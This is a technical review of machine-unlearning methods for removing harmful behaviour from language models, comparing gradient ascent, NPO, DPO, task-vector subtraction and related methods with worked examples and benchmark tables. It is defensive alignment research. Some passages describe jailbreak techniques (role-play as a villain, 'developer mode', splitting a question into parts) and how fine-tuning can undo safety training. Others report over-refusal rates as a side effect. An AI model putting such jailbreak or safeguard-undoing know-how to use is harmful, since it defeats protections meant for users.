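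The evidence on ordinary questions is also weak. A reward model scored OPT-1.3B's answers to TruthfulQA questions higher after unlearning with the mismatch loss (−2.98) than before (−3.60), which Yao and colleagues attribute to chance in sampling. One of the answers given after unlearning, to a question about what "AD" means in the Gregorian calendar, began with the claim that time doesn't necessarily advance around the sun. The original model's answers were also poor, so a similar score after unlearning is little evidence of whether a capable model would still answer well after the same training.

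Yao and colleagues also used the same losses to unlearn knowledge. They first trained the models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, then used part of the book as the forget set. Before unlearning, when they gave Llama 2 the beginning of a passage, it continued with recognisably similar text 81% of the time. After unlearning, it did so 0% or 1% of the time, and its output was mostly one repeated character. Such output would pass a test for leaked text even if the book were still in the weights.

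### Why a high loss was not enough

In an early experiment with gradient ascent (GA) on OPT-1.3B, the loss on harmful responses rose above 60 after about 200 batches. If this is an average per token, as is usual, the model typically gave each token of those responses a probability of around 10⁻²⁶. It still produced other harmful responses, including a slur when asked for insults. The harmful responses stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when the model produced nothing but whitespace. Yao and colleagues concluded that training must continue for three to five times as long after the loss has become abnormally high.

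The experiment shows a gap in their argument for GA, which lowers the probability of the response it is given but may let other harmful responses take its place. Their example is a question about hurting people, which an unaligned model is likely to answer with words such as "Gun" or "Poison". They argue that RLHF lowers the probability of these words only indirectly, whereas moving against the gradient of the harmful tokens is almost guaranteed to stop the harmful answers.

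A small calculation shows how. Suppose that only four next tokens are possible:

- harmful token A, with probability 0.60
- harmful token B, with probability 0.25
- the start of a refusal, with probability 0.05
- some other token, with probability 0.10

A language model gives each token a score, called a *logit*. An operation called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which produces probabilities that add up to 1. Adding 0.5 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its result by e^0.5, or about 1.65, before the division.

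The forget set contains only A. The gradient of the loss on A is A's probability minus 1 for A's own logit, and simply the token's probability for every other logit. This gives −0.40, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10. GA with a step size of 2 adds twice these amounts:

| | Harmful A | Harmful B | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
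| Share before division | 0.270 | 0.412 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| New probability | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The probability of A has nearly halved, and the loss on A has more than doubled, from 0.51 to 1.16. But the probability of a harmful token has fallen only from 0.85 to 0.79, because most of what A lost has gone to B. B's logit rose more than the refusal's because B was already more likely.

After a second step, the probabilities are about 0.05, 0.79, 0.05 and 0.12. The loss on A is now about 3, which looks like good progress, but the harmful total is back up to 0.84 and the refusal is slightly less likely than at the start.

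*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows more generally that when training lowers the probability of one output in a softmax model, the most likely of the remaining outputs always gains. The thesis calls this concentration of probability the *squeezing effect* and finds that it gets stronger as the unwanted output becomes less likely. In the example, the most likely remaining output was harmful token B, but in a model that already tended to refuse, it might have been the refusal.

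The calculation is greatly simplified. Real training changes weights that affect every token, so making A less likely usually makes similar tokens less likely too. A large forget set will also probably include B in some other pair. This may be how GA eventually removed the harmful responses in Yao and colleagues' experiment, though by then the model had also stopped producing words.

### Adding a preferred response

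DPO also lowers the probability of a bad response, but it names a better one. Let p₀ be the probability under the starting model and p the probability under the model in training. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is:

```
DPO loss = −(1/β) · average of log σ( β·log[p(y_w|x) / p₀(y_w|x)]
                                    − β·log[p(y_l|x) / p₀(y_l|x)] )
```

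The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how soon the training updates shrink as the probabilities of the two responses move apart.

In the example, the refusal is the preferred response and A is the rejected one. The sum in the softmax is the same for both responses and cancels out, so a DPO step changes only their two logits, by equal and opposite amounts. If it lowers A's logit by 0.8, as GA did, and raises the refusal's by 0.8, the new probabilities are about 0.37 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.15 for the refusal and 0.14 for the other token.

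Although A fell less than it did under GA, the harmful total is now lower (0.71 versus 0.79), and the refusal is three times as likely as before. B still gained probability because DPO did not lower its logit. With more steps, the refusal's share would keep growing relative to both A and B.

This comparison makes DPO look somewhat better than it is, because a real response is a long sequence of tokens and raising the probability of one sequence affects many others. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the DPO objective doesn't control which outputs gain the probability removed from the rejected response. If training keeps pushing down a rejected response that is already very unlikely, the preferred response can lose probability too, while outputs that were already likely gain it. The loss can still improve, since it depends only on the gap between the two responses.

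### Negative preference optimisation

GA's second problem is that it has no stopping point. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that the loss on a response grows without limit as the response's probability approaches zero, so GA can always increase the loss by lowering the probability further. The steps also get larger. In the example, the first step lowered A's logit by 0.8 and the second by 1.4. Later steps would approach 2, even though A's probability would already be close to zero.

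Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blamed this for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which a model under GA quickly loses its general abilities and starts to write gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), starts from DPO. A harmful pair supplies a rejected response but no preferred one, so they drop the preferred term from the DPO loss. If r is the current probability of the harmful response divided by its starting probability, what remains is:

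```
NPO loss = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β·log r)
         =  (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)
```

The second line follows from the definition of σ. As the response becomes impossible, r approaches 0 and so does the loss, which means that NPO has a floor where GA has none. Differentiating the second line gives the gradient:

```
GA gradient  = average of      ∇ log p(y_f | x_f)
NPO gradient = average of  W · ∇ log p(y_f | x_f),   where W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)
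```

The two methods push in the same direction for each pair, but NPO multiplies the push by W. At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and the first step is the same as in GA. This is why the loss has a 2 where DPO has a 1. With β set to 1, W falls to 0.67 when the response is half as likely as at the start, 0.18 when it is a tenth as likely and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. NPO therefore mostly stops training on pairs whose responses have already become much less likely and concentrates on the others. With a smaller β, W falls more slowly, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes GA.

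A smaller β makes sense for long responses because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If each token of a 100-token response becomes half as likely, r is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With β at 0.1, r^β is still 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001, and W is about 0.002.

For a simple two-class classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of training steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. They also tested NPO on Llama 2 7B with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The goal is to make the model forget some of the authors, so that it behaves like a model retrained without them. When the forget set held 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set produced outputs that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the retrained model's, while keeping most of the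 model's general ability. With GA, the match with the retrained model improved briefly and then got far worse, so a developer would have had to stop training at exactly the right moment.

These were tests of forgetting facts, and Zhang and colleagues didn't try NPO on harmful responses. The shrinking weight also doesn't always prevent collapse. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) lists scores on MUSE-News, a benchmark for unlearning news articles. Without a retain loss, GA and NPO both lowered the model's knowledge score on the articles it should have remembered from 55.2 to 0. With a retain loss, NPO lowered that score only to 40.5, but the model still scored 54.6 on the articles it should have forgotten, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for a model trained without those articles.

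NPO also leaves the problem of the other harmful token unsolved, since it changes the speed of the push but not its direction. In the four-token example, the first NPO step gives the same result as GA. A second step with β = 1 raises the harmful total from 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.84 under GA. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found a similar effect in real models. As GA and NPO suppressed the target responses, both at first raised the probability of other likely responses, many of which meant much the same thing. Tang and Khanna's *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which studies models that lie to users, makes the same criticism of NPO, that the loss specifies what should become unlikely but not what should replace it.

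### Subtracting a harmful model

Training a copy of the model to behave badly and subtracting the change, which reduced toxicity more than RMU did in Kadhe and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, avoids gradient ascent altogether. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method and call the change a *task vector*:

```
task vector   = weights after fine-tuning − original weights
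edited model  = original weights − λ · task vector
```

The developer picks λ, which sets the size of the edit, by testing several values on held-out data. Unlike GA, the fine-tuning here is ordinary training. Its loss can't go below zero, and its gradients normally shrink as the model learns the examples, so the developer doesn't have to stop it early to keep it from diverging.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting change in weights, called the task vector, from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text, increased only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on harmless comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2.

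GA reduced the toxic share to 0%, but raised perplexity above ten billion. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so this model was far worse than guessing. As in Yao and colleagues' experiments, the model produced no harmful output but could no longer write coherent text.

Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU) applies subtraction to harmful pairs. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) thought that plain fine-tuning captured too little of the harmful behaviour, so they trained the bad copy with three losses. The first trains it on the harmful responses. The second pairs each harmful prompt with harmful responses to other prompts, so that the copy learns a wider range of harmful responses. The third is meant to push the copy's responses to ordinary prompts away from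 the original model's, in the hope that subtraction will then protect those responses. They then subtract the full change in weights from the original weights (λ = 1).

They used the same two datasets as Yao and colleagues and had GPT-4 judge harmfulness. On Llama 2 7B, SKU reduced harmful responses about as much as the two GA methods did, and its perplexity was about 50 times lower. Plain task-vector subtraction kept a similar level of general ability but left at least ten times as many harmful responses.

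Subtraction relies on the assumption that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect on behaviour. It also removes everything the copy learned, which for a model fine-tuned on toxic comments includes informal English and online arguments as well as abuse. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama 2 7B without harming other abilities, unlike in Zephyr. The paper's remedy is to compare the toxic vector with vectors from unrelated training, such as on physics books and novels about Rome, and to subtract only the part unique to the toxic vector. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

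## Whether harmful examples alone can replace preference alignment

Gradient ascent, NPO and task-vector subtraction can all run without a single good answer to a harmful prompt. Yao and colleagues built an argument on this, which is that a developer with little money could use unlearning in place of RLHF. The argument has four premises:

- Harmful examples cost less to collect than good answers, which people often have to write.
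- The training costs about as much as ordinary fine-tuning, which is far less than RLHF.
- A developer who can't afford both should stop harmful outputs before trying to produce helpful ones.
- Unlearning reduces harmful responses at least as well as RLHF does.

### The cost of the examples

Human writers are a real cost in the supervised fine-tuning stage of RLHF. They are a smaller cost in the comparison stage, where the model usually writes both responses and people only say which they prefer. Building a forget set also requires judgements about which responses are harmful. User reports provide these judgements for free, but red teaming needs a person or a classifier to make them.

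The method still needs good answers to ordinary prompts, because the normal loss that kept OPT-1.3B from collapsing depends on them. Yao and colleagues could fairly reply that these are plentiful, while good answers to harmful prompts are scarce.

A developer may not need many safety examples, though. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, treat safety training as a special case of unlearning. They started from a copy of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and trained it on 20,000 of those instructions plus 2,000 safety examples. The share of safe responses to harmful test instructions rose from 46% to between 96% and 98%, depending on the optimiser. They call the safety examples a forget set, but the training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on right answers. It also raised the rate of over-refusal (declining harmless requests that resemble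 harmful ones) on the XSTest benchmark from 0.4% to between 28% and 30%.

Harmful examples also vary in how much good they do. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, accept the cost argument but tested what unlearning particular examples does to alignment. For Llama 2, they drew 150 random groups of 32 bad examples and measured the effect of unlearning each group. Some groups improved the model's alignment score and others made it worse. They approximate the effect of a single example as:

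```
change in alignment  ≈  −(ω/2) · ∇J · ∇(forget loss)
```

Here J is the average reward of the model's responses, ω is the weight given to the example, and the forget loss falls as the bad response becomes less likely. The change is positive only if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, so that the same update to the model's parameters makes the bad response less likely and raises the average reward. This may not happen, because the probability taken from one bad response can go to another, as in the four-token example.

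Feng and colleagues propose selecting and weighting the harmful examples by their effect on J. However, J depends on a reward model trained on preferred and rejected responses, so a developer who follows this advice still needs the preference data that negative-only training was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The cost of training

In Yao and colleagues' tests of OPT-1.3B on a single A100 chip, unlearning took about 2% as long as the full RLHF pipeline, including supervised fine-tuning.

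This figure depends on how much data each method gets. GA stopped after 1,000 batches of two, so it processed at most 2,000 harmful pairs. At the same speed, a forget set of 40,000 pairs would take twenty times as long, or about 40% of the RLHF pipeline's time.

A more serious problem is that RLHF is no longer the only alternative to unlearning. DPO needs no reward model or newly generated responses, so it takes about as much compute as unlearning. It processes two responses per item, while GA with all three losses processes at least three, and both also need the starting model's probabilities. Yao and colleagues didn't include DPO in their timings.

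Leaving out good answers also saves less than it used to. Yao and colleagues assumed that the developer had no other model that could write them. That was reasonable for someone working with OPT, but developers can now download open models that refuse harmful requests in fluent English, and have one write a refusal for every prompt in the forget set. Using a single stock sentence instead takes almost no effort. Either way, the harmful pairs become preference pairs for DPO. Leaving out the refusals now mostly saves the developer the work of checking them.

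### Stopping harm before being helpful

Yao and colleagues argue that undesirable outputs often do more damage than desirable ones can make up for. For example, a user might lose trust in a model after one undesirable answer among hundreds. They conclude that when resources are short, a nonsensical or irrelevant reply to a harmful prompt is acceptable.

This seems right for someone who wants help with a poisoning, but less convincing for many of the other prompts labelled harmful in datasets. One prompt in Yao and colleagues' paper asks whether thin or fat people look better, and a decent model could answer that kindly. A person who asks for ways to end their life needs a reply that directs them to help, and a row of blanks may harm them. Zhong and colleagues excluded methods without a target response from their safety experiment, reasoning that these methods can't produce the refusals the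 task requires.

A basic refusal takes almost no extra work to provide, which also weakens the premise's assumption that the developer has to choose between the two goals. Yao and colleagues' gibberish filter supplies one, and the training still uses only negative examples. The refusal doesn't help a person who needed a real answer, but it removes most of the reason for accepting gibberish.

### The comparison with RLHF

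The evidence that unlearning matches RLHF comes from one experiment on OPT-1.3B. Yao and colleagues ran RLHF with mostly default settings on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied the harmful pairs. The table shows results on 200 harmful prompts not seen in training. The last column is a reward model's average score for answers to ordinary questions, where higher is better.

| Training | Harmful responses | Share of distinct tokens | Score on ordinary questions |
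|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| GA | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| GA with mismatch loss | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| GA with a fixed refusal | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

According to the paper's abstract, unlearning achieved better alignment than RLHF. In their slides for NeurIPS 2024, Yao and colleagues called the performance "comparable", which is closer to the reported results.

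GA produced a lower rate of harmful responses than RLHF (3% versus 7.5%), but its output was mostly repetition. The classifier checked responses only for harm, so blank responses would presumably have scored about 0%.

With the mismatch loss, unlearning produces text varied enough to compare with RLHF's, but the difference between 7% for unlearning and 7.5% for RLHF is one response in 200. On prompts from the forget set, RLHF has the lower rate, at 4% compared with 6% for unlearning. The two methods are level on this measure, which doesn't reflect that the unlearned model's replies were often irrelevant to the question.

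The classifier's training on PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't necessarily favour unlearning over RLHF, since both methods used that dataset. The score on ordinary questions favours unlearning, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, which was also the retain set for unlearning but was not used that way in RLHF.

The version with a fixed refusal did best overall, but it doesn't train on harmful examples alone. Its training data has the same three parts as a DPO item. *SIMU* (2025), another unlearning paper, also counts set replies such as "I don't know" as positive examples. The best result in the table therefore supports adding a good answer, even if every prompt gets the same one.

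Supervised fine-tuning did badly here, at 38%, although Zhong and colleagues got nearly all responses safe with 2,000 examples. The two results come from different models and different data. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, examined public preference data and found that the preferred responses were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that a worrying share of the preferred responses were toxic. A model trained to imitate them will learn some harmful ones. This supports the case for harmful examples independently of cost, because people may be better at recognising a bad response than at choosing a good one.

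### A comparison with DPO on jailbreak prompts

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, using DPO instead of RLHF. They took four small chat models that already had safety training and tried to specialise each one in either medicine or mathematics while making it safer. For unlearning, they applied GA to 40,000 harmful examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF family of datasets. For DPO, they used 40,000 preference pairs from the same family. Both methods also included ordinary training on examples from the chosen subject. When the unlearned model's output was close to random, software replaced it with a fixed refusal, much as Yao and colleagues had done.

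The researchers tested the models on 317 harmful questions, first on their own and then combined with 20 jailbreak prompts. Some prompts instructed the model to play a villain or enter a "developer mode", and others split the question into parts for the model to reassemble. A classifier from another research group labelled the responses as safe or unsafe.

On plain questions, unlearning reduced the rate of harmful responses to 0% for every model and both subjects, while DPO left between 0% and 4.6%. The results were very different on jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that succeeded, with one figure for each of the two sets of questions.

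| Model | Original | Medicine: DPO | Medicine: unlearning | Maths: DPO | Maths: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 / 51.1 | 6.7 / 5.3 | 21.0 / 22.9 | 16.3 / 12.8 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1 / 10.2 | 3.5 / 2.5 | 25.5 / 23.3 | 8.7 / 5.4 | 10.7 / 9.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 14.2 / 11.1 | 20.8 / 20.1 | 22.5 / 22.9 | 19.6 / 18.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.2 / 26.6 | 28.6 / 25.8 | 42.1 / 41.9 | 28.5 / 26.5 | 42.0 / 41.7 |

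For medicine, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the unlearned models 21–42% of the time, compared with 2.5–29% for models trained with DPO. Three of the four unlearned models were easier to jailbreak than the original models. The medical training largely explains this, since it alone raised the success rate to 39–60%. Unlearning reversed part of that increase on every model, though only a little on OLMo 2 7B.

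The mathematics results are mixed. On the two smallest models, unlearning stopped nearly every jailbreak prompt and DPO did not. DPO scored better on safety on the two larger ones, but on Llama 3.2 3B its lead was slight and the model barely learned any mathematics. It solved 17% of a set of school word problems after DPO, compared with 62% after unlearning. DPO also had almost no effect on OLMo 2 7B in either subject.

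DPO was the more dependable method in medicine, but neither method was dependable across the whole experiment. The results show more clearly that developers need to test with more than plain harmful questions. All eight unlearned models scored 0% on those questions, although some resisted jailbreak prompts and others answered 42% of them harmfully.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Each DPO item contains two responses, while a forget-set item contains only one, so DPO had more text to learn from. The reported plain unlearning runs also use the same balance between forgetting and retaining as the researchers' own method, and a different balance might have suited them better.

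GA may also be a poor way to use harmful examples. Sasaki and colleagues used the same 40,000 examples with an adapted version of SKU, which trains a harmful copy of the model and subtracts the resulting change from the original. Jailbreak prompts then succeeded 4% to 12% of the time across all four models and both subjects. SKU did far better than DPO on both OLMo models, and about as well or slightly worse in most of the Llama results. In medicine, however, SKU scored below DPO on every model at summarising patients' questions. The jailbreak results are still the best evidence in the paper that harmful examples can compete with preference pairs.

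Sasaki and colleagues offer an explanation for GA's weakness, based on a two-dimensional plot of the model's final-layer representations of different kinds of prompt. GA had affected the region where plain harmful questions lie, but adding a jailbreak prompt moved some questions towards the region of ordinary requests, where the model still answered normally. Such plots can distort distances, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

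### Forgetting everything outside one subject

In Sasaki and colleagues' own method, Exclusive Unlearning, the developer supplies examples of what the model should keep, and training removes everything else without using harmful examples.

For the forget set, the model writes its own text. Software starts the chat format, lets the model invent a user's message of 64 tokens, and then has it write a reply of 128 tokens. The sampling settings encourage variety, and the researchers collected 40,000 such exchanges. Training lowers the probability of this text while fine-tuning the model on the subject to keep:

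```
forget loss = average of log p(x), over texts x that the model writes
            = KL(p ‖ uniform) − T · log V

total loss  = λ · forget loss + (1 − λ) · retain loss
```

T is the text's length in tokens and V is the vocabulary size. The second line holds because a uniform model gives each token a probability of 1/V, whatever the text. T and V are fixed, so lowering the forget loss moves the model's predictions towards uniform guessing.

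Sampling the text from the model's own predictions may avoid the problem in the four-token example, where probability moved to a harmful response outside the forget set. If another response became likely, it would tend to appear in the samples, and training would lower its probability too.

Jailbreak prompts succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on all four models and in both subjects. In ratings by GPT-5, the medical models' free-form answers were about as good as those of models trained only on medical data.

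The model loses nearly everything else it could do. After training for medicine, OLMo 2 7B's score fell from 71% to 0.4% on the school word problems, and from 44% to 23% on the general exam MMLU, slightly below guessing. Some abilities close to medicine survived, such as answering questions about sleep. The researchers recommend the method only for specialised products, where the developer can say exactly what the model needs to do.

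The protection is also fragile. When the researchers fine-tuned one of these models on 400 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, the attack success rate rose back to about 40%. They take this as a sign that the training suppresses harmful abilities without erasing them. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own records could accidentally undo the protection.

### Taking the good answers from the model itself

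Duan and colleagues wanted to use human judgements only of bad responses, because the preferred responses in public data are unreliable. But they thought that simply lowering the probability of bad responses would ruin the model. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), replaces the preferred responses with the model's own.

For each harmful prompt x with a bad response y_l, the model writes K responses of its own, y₁ to y_K. With p₀ for the original model, the loss in their experiments is:

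```
D²O loss = − average of log σ( (β/K) · Σᵢ log[p(yᵢ|x) / p₀(yᵢ|x)]
                               −  α  ·    log[p(y_l|x) / p₀(y_l|x)] )
```

The method is DPO with an average over K responses instead of a single preferred one. If one of the K is harmful, the others dilute its effect. The researchers used 11 responses per prompt and set α and β to 0.1.

They tested it on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with about 14,000 training prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. One reward model scored harmfulness (lower is better) and another scored helpfulness. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the original model's.

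| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| GA | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| Bad responses only, with an NPO-type loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| DPO on the dataset's own pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO with self-generated responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D²O, samples written without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

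In Duan and colleagues' experiments, GA barely changed the model's harmfulness, helpfulness or MMLU accuracy. They describe this as "catastrophic unlearning", meaning that GA destroyed the model's abilities, but it seems more likely that the training was too weak to do much. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, GA changed the model drastically, which fits the method's lack of a stopping point.

The third and fourth rows offer a more interesting comparison. The researchers removed the self-generated responses from D²O, which left the NPO loss up to a constant factor. Training on these negative examples alone did about as well on all three measures as DPO on the dataset's own pairs, so the human-preferred responses added almost nothing in this experiment. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) adds a little support of a different kind, reporting signs that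 NPO moves a model towards a stable target during training even though the data includes no preferred responses.

However, improving the preferred responses made a large difference. DPO's score improved from −1.02 to −2.97 when self-generated responses replaced the dataset's preferred ones, and D²O scored better still.

The researchers gave the model various instructions, including moral ones, as it wrote these responses, so that they would be fairly harmless from the start. Without those instructions, D²O's harmfulness score was 1.09, close to the original model's. A person had therefore still told the model what a good response should be like, using a few sentences of instruction instead of thousands of labels. "Human-labelled negatives only" accurately describes the data, but the training still includes right answers.

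Duan and colleagues also tested the effect of improving the good answers. They had Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, correct its own responses and used GPT-4o to check them. The harmfulness score hardly moved, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. This gives some support to Yao and colleagues' view that stopping harm and being helpful are separate tasks, and that the first depends mostly on bad examples. It also shows that a developer who uses only bad examples misses out on gains in helpfulness.

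D²O saves on human labelling but requires considerable computation. Generating the responses took so long that the researchers produced most of them before training began, and they list the computational demand among the method's limitations.

### Unlearning together with preference training

Some more recent work uses unlearning to support training on good answers. The method in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) trains the model to refuse, even when a harmful response is already partly written. It also applies NPO to full harmful responses because, according to the paper, refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, where a clever prompt can reach it.

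The researchers in that work fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of harmful prompts and responses until it answers such requests freely, then use the copy to write many more harmful responses. Harmful examples have become even cheaper to produce than Yao and colleagues expected, but refusals have also become cheaper to produce.

Yao and colleagues also say that unlearning works especially well when the developer knows which training examples cause the bad behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*. They describe language-model unlearning as a proposed alternative to RLHF, but their own method repairs a model that has already been through RLHF.

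The method starts from prompts to which the model still responds badly. For each one, it searches the preference data for the comparisons that best explain the bad response. It selects a small set whose representations are close to that of the response and whose weighted average comes as close to it as possible. These comparisons may have taught the reward model to score the response too highly, for instance because an annotator picked the wrong answer.

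The language model can't unlearn these comparisons directly, because it produces single responses and each comparison is a choice between two. The researchers instead apply unlearning to the reward model, lowering the probability it assigns to the misleading choices. They then train the language model to score well under the corrected reward model on the prompts it had handled badly. During this training, a KL penalty keeps its responses to the other prompts close to what they were.

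## How far the effect spreads beyond the examples

Nobody can list every harmful request in advance, so a forget set is useful only if training on it also changes how the model responds to requests outside the set. Yao and colleagues saw this happen with unseen prompts, but those came from the same dataset as the training prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that a model trained against a small set of harmful responses also stops giving harmful responses on quite different subjects, which they call a ripple effect.

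### One hundred harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues randomly split the 200 standard harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, into 100 for training and 100 for testing. HarmBench's developers had chosen the requests to differ from one another. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and a version of Llama 3 without safety training wrote a harmful response. The researchers checked both by hand. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations to protect the models' general abilities, but no jailbreak prompts.

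Their method, Safe Unlearning, applies the NPO loss to the harmful responses and ordinary training to the refusals and conversations, so it isn't negative-only. They compared it with supervised training on the refusals, DPO with a large and a small β, RMU, and Circuit Breaker, which pushes the model's representations of harmful responses towards right angles with the original ones.

The main test combined the 100 unseen requests with ten jailbreak prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, the perplexity of sample harmful responses to the unseen requests, and the percentage of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. Each cell lists Llama 3.1 8B first, then Mistral 7B.

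| Training | Harmful responses | Perplexity of harmful responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 67.8 / 74.2 | 1.7 / 1.8 | 4.0 / 2.8 |
| Supervised refusals | 54.3 / 27.3 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 4.4 / 5.6 |
| DPO, large β | 24.1 / 7.7 | 2.2 / 40 | 8.8 / 17.6 |
| DPO, small β | 0.2 / 0.4 | 855,000 / 16,700,000 | 35.6 / 24.4 |
| RMU | 0.5 / 14.6 | 33,700 / 4,580 | 11.6 / 2.0 |
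| Circuit Breaker | 3.9 / 7.4 | 1,760,000 / 21,500 | 5.2 / 10.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 / 1.7 | 589,000 / 763,000 | 29.6 / 7.2 |

On Llama, supervised refusal training left 54.3% of responses to unseen requests harmful, while Safe Unlearning left 0.8%. Safe Unlearning did almost as well on these requests as on the training requests, where 0.1% of responses were harmful. MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both models. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

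DPO with a small β did as well as Safe Unlearning, so the experiment doesn't show that unlearning beats preference alignment. How strongly the training lowers the probability of harmful responses seems to matter more. Supervised refusal training hardly lowers it, as the perplexities in the table show.

Safe Unlearning with 100 examples had a wide effect, but the protection has limits. An automated attack that keeps rewording a request still succeeded on 15% of the unseen requests against Llama and 26% against Mistral. Sasaki and colleagues also found that plain GA on 40,000 harmful examples often failed against jailbreak prompts.

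### What harmful responses have in common

Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to similarities among the harmful responses. When they plotted the unmodified Llama's final-layer representations, plain harmful requests formed one cluster, but adding different jailbreak prompts moved them into new clusters. A model that has learned to refuse requests in the original cluster may therefore not refuse the reworded versions. The harmful responses clustered together and apart from harmless ones, whatever their subject, so training against a few of them could plausibly affect the rest.

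Harmful responses also share steps and phrases. For instance, using false identity documents appears in responses about several crimes. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a harmful response to an unseen request about airport security, unlearning had reduced the probability of the false-ID step from 0.153 to less than one in a million. Unlearning also affected words specific to unseen requests. In a response about hiring a killer, the probability of "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004.

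After unlearning, the probability that the model would begin its response to an unseen request about sabotaging a laboratory with "Here" fell from 0.23 to almost zero, while for a question about business etiquette in Japan it stayed at 0.93. So the model avoided that opening when the request was harmful, rather than losing it altogether.

### Improbable or forgotten

Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as a loss of knowledge, and write that unlearning directly removes harmful knowledge. They define harmful knowledge as everything needed to produce a harmful response, including a racist joke as well as the steps for making a bomb. Under that definition, almost any change that stops the response counts as forgetting, so the definition doesn't distinguish unlearning a behaviour from unlearning knowledge.

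The very high perplexities are evidence against forgetting. After Safe Unlearning, Llama's perplexity on the harmful responses was 589,000, compared with about 128,000 for uniform guessing. A model that had never learned about explosives would still predict the ordinary English words in a set of instructions fairly well, so its perplexity would be much lower. To make a harmful response less likely than random tokens while still predicting ordinary text normally, the model has to be able to distinguish harmful responses from ordinary text.

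The spread across subjects is also hard to explain as a loss of facts. Instructions for shoplifting and bomb-making share little beyond general advice such as avoiding attention. If training against responses about theft removed facts, it should remove those about shops and security tags long before any chemistry. The training seems more likely to have suppressed something general that the model uses when it complies with harmful requests.

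Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found direct evidence of such a shared component. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, and scored each weight by how much it contributed to harmful responses:

```
score of w = w · ∂L/∂w
```

L is the loss on a harmful response. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score, so removing a weight with a score of −0.6 would raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They zeroed only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Harmful responses to jailbreak prompts became much less common, and most general abilities remained.

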